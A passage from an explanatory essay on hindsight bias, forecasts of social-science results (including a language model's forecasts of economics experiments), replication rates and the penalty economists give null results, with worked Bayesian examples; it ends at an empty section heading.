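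Yudkowsky uses the same trick in *Hindsight Devalues Science*, then suggests that he may have reversed the findings a second time. He asks whether thinking about them feels different now that the reader doesn't know the answer. Proverbs similarly supply people with explanations. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* points out that "Haste makes waste" and "He who hesitates is lost" each make sense alone but look foolish together.

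Lazarsfeld's list is a good demonstration but weak evidence, because he never asked his readers what they would have predicted, and they had good reason to believe a reviewer's account of a book. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. Measuring it requires a comparison with people who do not know the outcome.

### One war with four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff made that comparison in three experiments with Israeli university students, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. In one passage, about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814, students read that the Gurkhas were few but brave, that the older British commanders were used to fighting on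 plains, and that the troops suffered from heat and cold. The students then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes.

One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. The British actually won, so three of the four endings were false. The table gives the average probability for each outcome in one run of the experiment, with 20 students in each group.

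| Outcome | Group with no ending | Group that read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| Total | 99.7% | 170.6% |

Students gave whichever ending they read a higher probability than the first group did. The four figures in the last column add up to 171%, although only one outcome could happen. Each student's four probabilities added up to 100%, so no single student was inconsistent. The problem appears only when one compares the groups, as with the witch trials that Spee described.

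Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students, using accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and of two patients in psychotherapy. This gave him 24 comparisons. In all of them, being told an outcome raised the probability students gave it, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Only about 2% of the students who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

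The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 4.3 among students given no ending, 5.8 among those who read that the British had won, and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff thinks that people immediately fit an outcome into everything else they know about the situation, so the facts that point towards it stand out. They may also reason backwards from the ending, which can hide the other ways events could have gone, just as solving a maze from the exit hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could get lost.

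### Trying to ignore the outcome

In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the same passages with endings, but asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. This hardly helped. On average, they rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it, which was not significantly different from the earlier 10.8. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not seen an ending, had answered. For the reported outcome, those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

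Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memory of real forecasts, in a study first reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff, 1974). Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same students tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

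Many events that the students had called very unlikely did happen, which should have taught them to be more cautious about assigning low probabilities. But they remembered hardly any such cases. Fischhoff thinks this is the most serious consequence of hindsight bias, because people who underestimate how often they were surprised have little reason to change the beliefs that misled them. Fischhoff's *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* reports that people similarly underrated how much they had learned from reading general-knowledge facts.

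### Readers of scientific results

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) asked whether the same thing happens when people read about scientific experiments. In one of their examples, researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, and watch whether it looks after newborn pups. People in the hindsight group read either that the first rat had looked after the pups or that it had not, and estimated how likely it was that ten more rats would do the same. People in the foresight group were not told the result. They estimated how likely it was that ten more rats would do the same if the first rat looked after the pups, and again if it did not.

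The hindsight group, which knew the first result, was more confident that it would repeat than the group that had to suppose it. Both groups were estimating the same probability for the next ten rats, conditional on the first result, so their answers should have been the same.

Readers who make this mistake will think a study's result was predictable and the study therefore unnecessary. They will also trust a single observation too much. Either error makes repeating the study seem less necessary than it is.

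### Have these experiments replicated?

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) ran very close replications of both papers. With 890 participants, they repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked people to ignore the ending, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, this means the average person who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than 73% of those who did not. With 608 participants, they repeated one of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments and found an effect of 0.40. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues had found an average hindsight effect of 0.39 in a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies.

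FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online catalogue of replications, also records two failures to replicate Fischhoff's experiment. These may be the same failure listed twice, since both studies added a test of whether depressive symptoms alter the bias, and their summaries describe the null result in nearly the same words.

In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, and concluded that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability. Their pooled estimate was 0.12 standard deviations. The abstract gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which can't be entirely right, because an ordinary interval would be centred on the estimate.

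If the upper limit is correct, the study rules out an effect as large as the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found. By the likelihood ratio formula for a single effect size, the result is then about six times as likely if there is no effect as if the effect is 0.39, but slightly more likely if the effect is 0.20 than if there is none. This is good evidence that the bias was smaller in this sample than in most studies, but not much evidence that it was absent. The difference could come from the translation, the participants or the way they took part. Until someone tests these possibilities, the larger replication and the meta-analysis are better guides to the typical size of the bias.

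### How much hindsight does Bayes' rule allow?

The main objection to calling this a bias is that an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. A coin that lands heads is a little more likely to be weighted towards heads. Someone who knows little about wars in Nepal should likewise learn something from the news that the Gurkhas won one.

Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. The judge starts with a probability of 50% for a Gurkha victory. If the Gurkhas win again, they have won three out of five, and the judge can reasonably move to 60%. More generally, suppose someone gives an outcome a probability p, and that their knowledge is worth as much as n comparable cases. After the outcome occurs once more, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

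(np + 1) / (n + 1),

which is an increase of (1 − p)/(n + 1). The less a person knew beforehand, the more a single case should teach them.

The increase in Fischhoff's first experiment was not too large by this standard. The four outcomes shared 100%, so their average starting probability was 25%, and the average increase of 10.8 points corresponds to an n of about 6. Six comparable cases is a lot of knowledge to credit to students who had read a single paragraph. The largest increase, from 33.8% to 57.2% for a British victory, corresponds to an n of slightly less than 2, which is not absurd either.

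The formula also predicts his finding that the odds of unlikely outcomes rose by a larger factor than those of likely ones. Fischhoff accepted that the students might have been learning from the outcomes they were told, and that nobody can say what the correct probability was for a war that happened only once. His first experiment therefore doesn't show that the students reasoned badly.

Participants' answers in the later experiments are harder to defend, because they were asked what someone who did not know the outcome would say, or did say, rather than how likely the outcome was. The ending may be a good reason to think that a British victory was likely all along, but it does not change what students thought before they read it. Nixon's visit to Mao could not change the numbers that Fischhoff and Beyth's students had already written down. In Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment, the foresight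 group had already taken the first result into account.

Some shift toward the known outcome can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence of what people would have predicted. If forecasts are usually good, people probably gave a high probability to whatever happened, so someone who has forgotten a forecast can use the outcome to reconstruct it. But the size of the shift this justifies depends on how much better than chance forecasts are. With four possible outcomes, blind guessing gives the true one 25% on average, so a shift of about 9 points would be justified only if students who weren't told the outcome gave the true one about 34%.

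In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who read no ending gave the true outcomes of the four events probabilities of 33.8%, 11.2%, 34.4% and 26.9%, an average of about 27%. That average would justify a shift of less than 2 points, though four events are too few for a precise figure. The students who read an ending could not know how badly the others had done, and they may have reasoned correctly from the false belief that people can foresee such events. In that case they still overrated how predictable the events were, but for a different reason.

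Some hindsight bias may be a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) describes experiments in which people estimated the populations of countries, learned some of the true figures and then tried to recall their estimates. Their recalled estimates shifted towards the truth even for countries whose figures they had not learned, as long as they had learned figures for others. People whose recall shifted this way had also become better at estimating populations they had never judged before. A replication with 300 people, using the sugar content of foods, found the same link.

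This makes sense if people reconstruct a forgotten estimate from what they know now. Someone who learns that most countries on a list have more people than they thought has good reason to raise their next estimate, but not their memory of the last one. If they raise both, they know more than they did but remember their earlier estimate wrongly, and relying on that memory will make them underestimate how much they have learned.

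### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

By 2012 psychologists had published more than 800 papers on hindsight bias and had distinguished three meanings of the term. The first is a false memory of one's own forecast, as with the students who misremembered their predictions about Nixon. The second is inevitability, the belief that events were bound to turn out as they did. The third is foreseeability, the belief that one could have seen the outcome coming.

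These need not occur together. For example, someone can think that an earthquake was inevitable but that nobody could have foreseen it. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated inevitability and foreseeability before and after learning an outcome. Afterwards, they remembered their expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been, as hindsight bias predicts. But they rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before.

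Some psychologists think that people adjust these feelings to cope with disappointment, since nobody is to blame for an outcome they could not have foreseen. That cannot fully explain the decline, because it held on average across good and bad outcomes. A researcher who sincerely reports being surprised by a result may still misremember what they had predicted, so they also need a record of the prediction.

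### "We knew that already"

People can say "of course" about a null result as easily as about a positive one, and either way they sound as if they had always believed it. If the children in Baby's First Years had scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on vocabulary, readers could have said that of course children do better when their parents can afford more books. The children in fact scored no higher, and readers could say that of course $333 a month is too little to change a child's development.

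The drug trial with 80% power shows how hindsight bias affects a reader's view of a study. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose, then, that a reader was 50% sure the drug works before seeing the trial's result and, whichever result appears, remembers giving it twice the odds they really did.

| Result | Real expectation | Remembered expectation | Prior belief in the drug this implies | Apparent change in belief | Real change in belief |
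|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 42.5% | 60% | 73% | up 21 points | up 44 points |
| Null | 57.5% | 73% | 29% | down 12 points | down 33 points |

The reader would remember leaning towards the right answer in either case. The two remembered expectations add up to 133%, for the same reason that the last column of the table for the Gurkha war adds up to 171%. Whichever way the trial came out, the reader would also think they had learned less than half of what they really learned from it. In this example, they underestimate what they learned by a larger proportion when the result is null. A referee who reasons like this may reject a null result because they think readers would learn nothing new from it.

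Raising a result's estimated probability by ten percentage points in hindsight would not be enough to make a very surprising result look obvious. If someone would have given a result a 5% chance beforehand, doubling the odds raises that to just under 10%. People who call such a result obvious must also be doing something else, such as treating a good explanation for it as proof that they expected it.

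Daphna Baratz tested this reaction directly in 1983. According to Read the Sequences, she showed students pairs of supposed social science findings, one true and the other its opposite. One of these findings was that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Students rated both the true and the false findings as what they "would have predicted". Wong (1995) likewise found that people judged both real findings from research on teaching and their opposites to be obvious.

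Two opposite claims can both be plausible before anyone has collected data, so it is reasonable to find either one easy to believe. But nobody can have predicted both, so when most people say they would have predicted whichever version they see, their saying so is almost no evidence that they would have. Some of them will be right, and some findings are predictable. To find out which, researchers have to ask people who have not seen the result to predict it, preferably in writing. Slovic and Fischhoff therefore thought that scientists had grounds to object when an observer called a result so predictable that the study was unnecessary.

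Historians of science face the same difficulty. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* lists the "critical experiment" among the myths that hindsight creates, and quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that a crucial experiment "is seen as crucial only decades later". The Michelson–Morley experiment fits this description well, because textbooks linked it to relativity only long afterwards.

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public, who had no stake in the result. Scientists often assume that researchers have the same bias about their own predictions, and recommend preregistration partly for that reason. Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026), quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, object that people have taken this assumption for granted, and they call it part of "Open Science folklore". Their objection is reasonable, because researchers might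 remember predictions they have worked on for years better than students remember a guess about Nixon. But preregistration also has benefits that do not depend on how well researchers remember their predictions, as in the case of Baby's First Years.

### Considering the opposite result

Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect. Fischhoff thinks this is because the outcome has already changed how they see everything else, so they can't tell which parts of their present view come from it, or how much their judgement has shifted, even when they know that it has.

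Slovic and Fischhoff had more success in reducing the effect of knowing the result when they made people consider how the research could have turned out otherwise. This probably helped because people who know a result quickly find reasons for it and seldom look for reasons to expect the opposite, so explaining the opposite result makes them find those reasons too. For example, someone reading that cash payments did not improve vocabulary could explain why they might have improved it. If that is just as easy, then the ease of explaining the real result is not a sign that anyone could have predicted it.

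The method reduces the bias but does not remove it. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* calls even this step inadequate and recommends looking for records from before the event, such as diaries, notebooks and the messages that reached commanders at Pearl Harbor before the attack. Douglas Freeman, a biographer of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, tried to avoid learning what happened after the period he was working on, though he presumably already knew that Lee had surrendered at Appomattox.

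## Researchers' forecasts recorded before the results

Fischhoff's experiments showed that people who know how a study came out are poor judges of what they would have predicted. Since 2020, social scientists have been able to avoid this problem by using the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast a study's results before anyone has seen them. Researchers can use these records to measure how well they predict each other's findings, and to compare a null result with what people expected as well as with zero.

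### How the platform works

Researchers with a study under way can post a survey describing it on the Social Science Prediction Platform. Forecasters spend five to twenty minutes on a survey and give numerical predictions. In one survey listed in the platform's newsletters, they predict how much the price of a laptop repair will differ between customers who follow different scripts. Fitzgerald used the platform to survey forecasters on how often economists' null claims would fail an equivalence test. BITSS's *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting* explains that forecasters can compare their predictions with the average and, once the study is finished, with the result.

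More than 4,700 people made forecasts for the Social Science Prediction Platform's first 100 projects, but its home page lists only 442 active forecasters. A paid panel takes most of the surveys, and a survey typically gets about 50 responses.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in *Science* in 2019 for a platform to collect forecasts of research results. Forecasts show how new a finding is, because nobody can call a result obvious if most experts predicted something else. They can also help null results get published, since an estimate near zero is more interesting when experts expected a large effect. A record of past forecasts also shows which experts to consult when choosing which treatments to test. However, a result that hardly anyone expected is more likely to be a mistake, as physicists thought Dayton Miller's ether wind was.

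### How accurate the forecasts are

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Vivalt advises funders and policymakers who collect forecasts to shrink the predicted effects by about half.

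In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the effects of 15 treatments, and the average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, because their separate errors partly cancelled out. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as excessive optimism.

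*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares scientists' predictions with crude rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and finds that the scientists were never consistently better and often did worse. This result and DellaVigna and Vivalt's more favorable findings can both be true, because forecasters can rank treatments correctly and still misjudge the size of their effects. Suppose a forecaster always predicts exactly twice the true effect. If the true effect is 0.10, the forecast of 0.20 and a forecast of zero both miss by 0.10. The forecaster ranks every treatment perfectly but is no more accurate than someone who always answers "no effect". Halving the forecasts would make them perfect, while rescaling can't improve the "no effect" rule because it gives the same answer of zero for every treatment. If the forecasts also contained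 random error, they would be less accurate than the rule.

Individual experts have trouble ranking treatments. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large randomised experiments. Only 65% of individuals correctly predicted which of two policies would have the larger effect, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Academics on the platform were slightly more accurate than other people, but those in a study's own field were no more accurate than other academics. The paid panel did better than other users, and people who did well on one study tended to do well on others, so DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving their forecasts more weight.

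Forecasters who said they were confident were less accurate. Vivalt explains that some forecasters are persistently overconfident, while the better ones tend to be less sure of themselves. But when the same person is more confident about one forecast than another, the more confident forecast is slightly more likely to be the better one. In an invented example, a careful forecaster misses by 0.08 when sure and 0.10 when unsure, and is sure 2 times in 10. An overconfident forecaster misses by 0.18 when sure and 0.20 when unsure, and is sure 8 times in 10. Both are more accurate when sure, but together their confident forecasts miss by 0.16 on average and their unsure ones by 0.12.

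People who consider themselves experts may also be harder to persuade. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, a random subset of PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners were told that a pilot of the trial had found no effect. This did not change their forecasts, which were far too optimistic, and self-declared experts were the most resistant to the information. Pilots are usually small, so ignoring a null result from one is not always a mistake, but these forecasters would have done better to take it into account.

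These figures come only from projects that researchers chose to post, and researchers who hope to show that a finding is surprising have more reason to collect forecasts than those testing a widely accepted claim. That would make forecasters look less accurate than they are. But a third of the projects had no results to compare with the forecasts. If disappointing studies take longer to appear, the true overestimate is larger than the one DellaVigna and Vivalt measured.

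### How predictable are experiments in economics?

The best recent evidence comes from forecasts by language models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the registrations and analysis plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access. The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. The table compares its forecasts with those of two simple rules. The typical errors are the square roots of Vivalt's mean squared errors, in standard deviations of the outcome.

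| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error without chance error in the results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Always zero | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last column, which covers only the 19 papers with usable standard errors, is the fairer test. Nobody can predict the chance error in a study's estimate, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would be slightly off.

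The model's forecasts also needed much less shrinking than people's to match the reported effects. When it predicted a larger effect, the reported effect was larger by 86% of the predicted difference on average. For five of the six models, close to 80% of results fell inside intervals meant to contain 80%, and errors were larger where the intervals were wider.

Some results may have leaked into the models' training data, but when Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers step by step, up to about half of them, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. The choice of papers is a bigger concern, because Vivalt needed detailed plans and results that matched them, and such studies may be unusually easy to forecast.

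Vivalt calls this a "perhaps sobering assessment" of economics and asks what researchers gain from studies that only modestly overturn what people already thought. The question is fair, but a typical forecast error of 0.12 is large when effects are usually about 0.20. A trial with a standard error of 0.05 would reduce a forecast user's uncertainty from 0.12 to less than 0.05, even if the result matched the forecast exactly. Whether the trial is worth its cost depends on whether this added precision could change a decision. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where forecasts are least certain and where an answer could change policy.

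### Reading a null result against a forecast

Suppose forecasters expected a programme to raise test scores by 0.20 standard deviations, and the trial finds 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05. The estimate is 0.4 standard errors from zero, so it is "non-significant", but it is also 3.6 standard errors below the forecast. The likelihood ratio is about 600 to 1 in favour of no effect over an effect of 0.20. If the forecasters had expected 0.02, they would have learned little from the same estimate. A significance test gives the same result in both cases because it compares the estimate only with zero.

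The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Example Research using the SSPP* features a paper by Manasi Deshpande and Rebecca Dizon-Ross, who asked whether parents invest less in a child who they expect will receive government benefits as an adult. They reported no such effect. In a trial, Vivalt and colleagues gave Americans $1,000 a month for three years, about 40% of their household income. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year but not afterwards. Vivalt writes that many experts had expected the money to make a bigger difference, which makes the later null result more informative than it would be if nobody had expected the programme to work.

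The figure of 3.6 treats the forecast as if it were exact. If the forecast f has a typical error τ, and the trial gives an estimate x with standard error s, the distance between them is

(f − x) / √(s² + τ²).

The answer depends heavily on the error used for τ. The table assumes 50 forecasters whose individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.15. For the typical error of a forecast, it uses the 0.12 from Vivalt's language model, though human forecasters' error is probably larger.

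| What the comparison allows for | Forecast | τ | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Chance in who answered the survey | 0.20 | 0.02 | 3.3 |
| Typical error of a forecast | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| Forecasters' optimism (forecast halved) | 0.10 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Optimism and typical error | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The right row depends on the claim. The 3.3 row fits the claim that researchers were wrong about this programme, because the only doubt is whether the 50 people who answered represent the rest. But someone who knows how such forecasts usually turn out should not have been surprised, since the result is only 0.6 standard errors from what the forecast implied, given that record. The result should still move their estimate from 0.10, give or take 0.12, to about 0.03.

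The same correction applies to Baby's First Years. Its estimate for vocabulary was about three standard errors below the 0.20 that the team expected from earlier studies. If those studies overstated the effect as much as forecasts usually do, 0.10 would have been a better expectation, and the estimate is only 1.7 standard errors below that.

An average forecast can also hide a disagreement. If half of the experts expect no effect and the other half expect 0.40, the average is 0.20, which no expert predicted. An estimate of 0.02 then makes the experts as a group look wrong, when half of them were nearly right and the rest were far off. Publishing the whole spread of forecasts would solve this problem. The small number of forecasters is a harder problem, because many of the same people on the paid panel answer survey after survey, and a belief they share will distort the results of every survey.

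### How often published findings hold up

Replications show how often a published positive result appears again when someone repeats the study, which is a different kind of baseline. The largest recent attempt, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology.

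Counted by paper, 49% of the replications gave a significant result in the original direction (95% interval 44% to 55%). Another 40% gave a null result, and 10% gave a significant result that contradicted the original pattern. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across disciplines, but the differences were not significant. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

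That does not mean half of the original findings were false. The project replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to be positive if chance has inflated its estimate, so some shrinkage in the effects was inevitable. The success rate also varied across the researchers' 13 measures, from 29% when success meant that the replication's confidence interval contained the original effect to 75% when it meant that the two studies pooled together were significant. The 75% overstates success because the pooled figure includes the original result that the replication was meant to check.

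The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the effects found in the original studies, but less power to detect smaller ones. A study with 99.6% power for a correlation of 0.25 has only about 44% power for one of 0.10, which was the median effect in the replications. Many of the null replications are therefore compatible with a small real effect, as are many of the null results in the cancer project, for the same reason.

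The sample was not fully random, because the researchers drew papers at random from the journals but could replicate only those for which they found data, money and a willing team. They started work on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Psychology papers made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of those finished.

With those reservations, a reader who knows nothing else about a positive finding in these fields can give it roughly an even chance of reaching significance again in a large replication, and expect the effect to be less than half as big. This may also explain why forecasters are too optimistic. Anyone who takes published effects at face value will predict about twice what a new study finds. DellaVigna and Vivalt's advice to halve the forecasts fits this explanation, though it doesn't show that forecasters reason this way.

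### Do researchers change their minds enough?

McDiarmid and colleagues tracked psychologists' beliefs before and after four large replication projects in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021). The thesis version, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), describes the method. Before the replications, 1,096 psychologists read summaries of the original findings. For each finding, they estimated the true effect and the probability that it was larger than 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers' cutoff for a trivial effect. After the replications, the psychologists learned the results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should have believed after seeing the results.

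The psychologists changed their beliefs as much as they had predicted they would, but less than the Bayesian model implied they should if they trusted the replications. Personal investment in an effect did not seem to make them update less, and they did not become more critical of a replication when its result conflicted with their beliefs. Those who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more.

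The words "if they trusted the replications" matter a great deal, because how far researchers should revise their expectations depends on that trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a psychologist expects an effect of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and many laboratories together find 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03. By Bayes' rule, the new expectation should be 0.06, because the replication is much more precise than the prior. But if the psychologist thinks that changes of setting or materials typically shift an effect by 0.15, the new expectation should be 0.18. Someone who moves from 0.40 to 0.18 might be stubborn or might have reasonable doubts about the replication.

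The advance predictions are some evidence that these psychologists did not discount the results to protect a favourite effect, though they may still have discounted them too much. Researchers who dislike a result can always find fault with the study afterwards, but before they knew which way the results would go, these psychologists had already said how much they would change their minds.

UC Merced (2021), where one of the study's authors works, reported that how much people updated their beliefs did not depend on whether the results differed from what they had expected, and took this as a hopeful sign. The finding is hopeful as evidence against motivated reasoning. Taken literally, though, it would be a fault in people's reasoning, because an unexpected result should change beliefs more than an expected one.

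Other experiments suggest a simpler reason for updating too little. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of real evaluations. The participants paid rather little attention to confidence intervals, which Vivalt treats as a new bias in *Variance neglect*. According to Vivalt (2025), people update too much on imprecise findings and too little on precise ones.

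Suppose a reader expects an effect of 0.20, give or take 0.10, and learns that a trial found 0.02. They should now expect 0.06 if the trial's standard error is 0.05, but 0.16 if it is 0.20. A reader who ignores the standard error might settle on 0.11 in both cases, giving the precise null too little weight and the imprecise one too much. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study were reading very precise results, because each replication project combined data from many laboratories. Neglecting that precision would make them revise their expectations too little, even if they trusted the replications completely.

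Vivalt and Coville also found that people updated more on good news than on bad. This breaks the rule that people should not expect evidence to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose a trial is equally likely to justify raising or lowering someone's estimate of a programme by 0.06. A person who makes the full upward change but only half the downward one will raise their estimate by an average of 0.015 per trial, whether or not the programme works.

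Before seeing any results, policymakers expected larger benefits from development programmes than practitioners and researchers did. They were also more certain of those benefits, although they said they knew the programmes less well. A null result is bad news for someone that optimistic, so they will tend to discount it even when the trial is large enough to deserve their full attention.

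## What happens to null results in economics

Economists expect journals to be less willing to publish null results, and in an experiment they rated studies with null results as worse and less important. But when other researchers followed up on trials that economists had registered in advance, most of the results they could find were null.

### The null result penalty

In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues showed economists descriptions of invented studies loosely based on real ones. They invited 14,087 researchers at 200 leading institutions, and 480 took part. About a quarter of the participants were PhD students, 7% were journal editors and 13% were associate editors.

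In one description, professors had given $8,000 each to 594 of 1,188 students from disadvantaged families, to see whether more of them would finish a degree. Some respondents read that the money had raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 in both versions, so only the first result was significant. Chopra and colleagues also varied the seniority and university of the supposed researchers to disguise the purpose of the experiment. Respondents then estimated the chance that a named journal would publish the study, and rated either its quality or its importance. In a separate experiment, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated how precise the result was.

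| Rating | Penalty for a null result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publication | 14.1 percentage points | 11.9 to 16.2 |
| Quality | 0.37 standard deviations | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Importance | 0.33 standard deviations | 0.22 to 0.43 |
| Precision | 1.27 standard deviations | 0.98 to 1.55 |

Respondents thought the null version of a study was about a quarter less likely to be published than the significant version. Editors penalised null results about as much as PhD students did.

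The precision ratings are the most surprising, because the standard errors were the same in both versions. Chopra and colleagues conclude that researchers judge precision by a crude rule of thumb. Some respondents may have compared the standard error, 2.9, with the estimate, since it is less than half the estimate of 6.6 but nearly three times the estimate of 1.1. By that standard, no study could measure an effect of zero precisely.

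Economists may have learned from experience to assume that null results are imprecise. Fitzgerald's equivalence tests showed that many published null claims in economics rest on imprecise estimates, and *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026) makes the related complaint that hardly anyone checks how informative null claims in finance are. But a reader who can see the standard error doesn't need to guess the precision from the result.

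Only 3.4% of the invited economists answered, and they were predicting editors' decisions rather than making them. The publication figure could therefore differ from what journals do. The ratings of quality and importance are harder to dismiss in this way because they were the respondents' own opinions.

### Surprising null results fare worse

Two-thirds of the descriptions also included a forecast. For the college grants, respondents read that 24 experts had predicted an average effect of either 5.7 or 0.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The table shows how much each result should change the estimate of someone who uses the experts' average and standard deviation as their prior.

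| Forecast | Result | Updated expectation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 1.1 (null) | 3.2 | −2.5 |
| 5.7 | 6.6 (significant) | 6.2 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 (null) | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.6 (significant) | 3.7 | +3.5 |

Respondents expected null results to face a publication penalty 6.3 percentage points larger when experts had predicted a large effect than when there was no forecast (95% interval 1.1 to 11.4). If journals valued studies for what readers learn from them, such a forecast should shrink the penalty or even turn it into a bonus, because the null result should then change beliefs five times as much as the significant one. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt had hoped that collecting forecasts would help null results get published, but this finding suggests that forecasts may sometimes make publication harder.

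A reader who trusts the experts might reasonably suspect that a study contradicting them was badly done. If so, quality ratings should also have fallen further when the experts had predicted a large effect. Chopra and colleagues found no significant difference and count this against the explanation. But their null result is too imprecise to rule it out, because the interval runs from 0.41 standard deviations lower to 0.24 higher and so includes an extra penalty larger than the original 0.37.

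### Most planned results are missing

Publication bias is the selection of studies for publication based on their results. It is hard to measure because nobody can count the studies that were never published. A registry helps because it lists the tests that researchers planned.

*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) tracked 317 studies, containing 5,057 hypotheses, that economists had added to the American Economic Association's trial registry between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% of them had publicly available results, and 64% of those results were null. The team found little evidence that null results were more likely to be missing than other results.

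To find out about the missing results, the team ran a trial on the researchers. Emailing one group a blank form for reporting results had no significant effect on how many became available. Others received a form already filled in with each of their hypotheses and the closest result the team had found. This raised the share of hypotheses with available results by 6.2 percentage points. Adding an offer of paid research assistance made no further difference.

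In slides on the same project, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues break down the explanations that researchers gave for 653 of the missing results:

| Explanation | Share of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| The intervention failed or never took place | 18% |
| The intervention took place, but they collected no data on this outcome | 31% |
| The data were bad | 6% |
| They had not finished the analysis | 20% |
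| The study had too little power | 19% |
| They disagreed with the team's reading of the registration | 5% |

So more than half of these hypotheses had no usable result to hide. The "too little power" category is more suspicious, because researchers may notice that a study was too small only after it fails to reach significance.

Of the results that the trial recovered, 68% were null, compared with 64% of those already available. The difference has a p-value of 0.56, which implies a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −9 to 17 points. If all the missing results resemble the recovered ones, a null result is about 90% as likely to be public as a significant one, with a range from roughly 60% to 125%.

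Those figures rule out severe suppression only if the recovered results are typical, and those results come from just 27 studies whose authors cooperated. More than half of those studies had been public but were so hard to find that the team had missed them. Still, the contrast with medicine is large. In a review of 74 antidepressant trials, drug companies and researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but had published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative.

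### How both findings can hold

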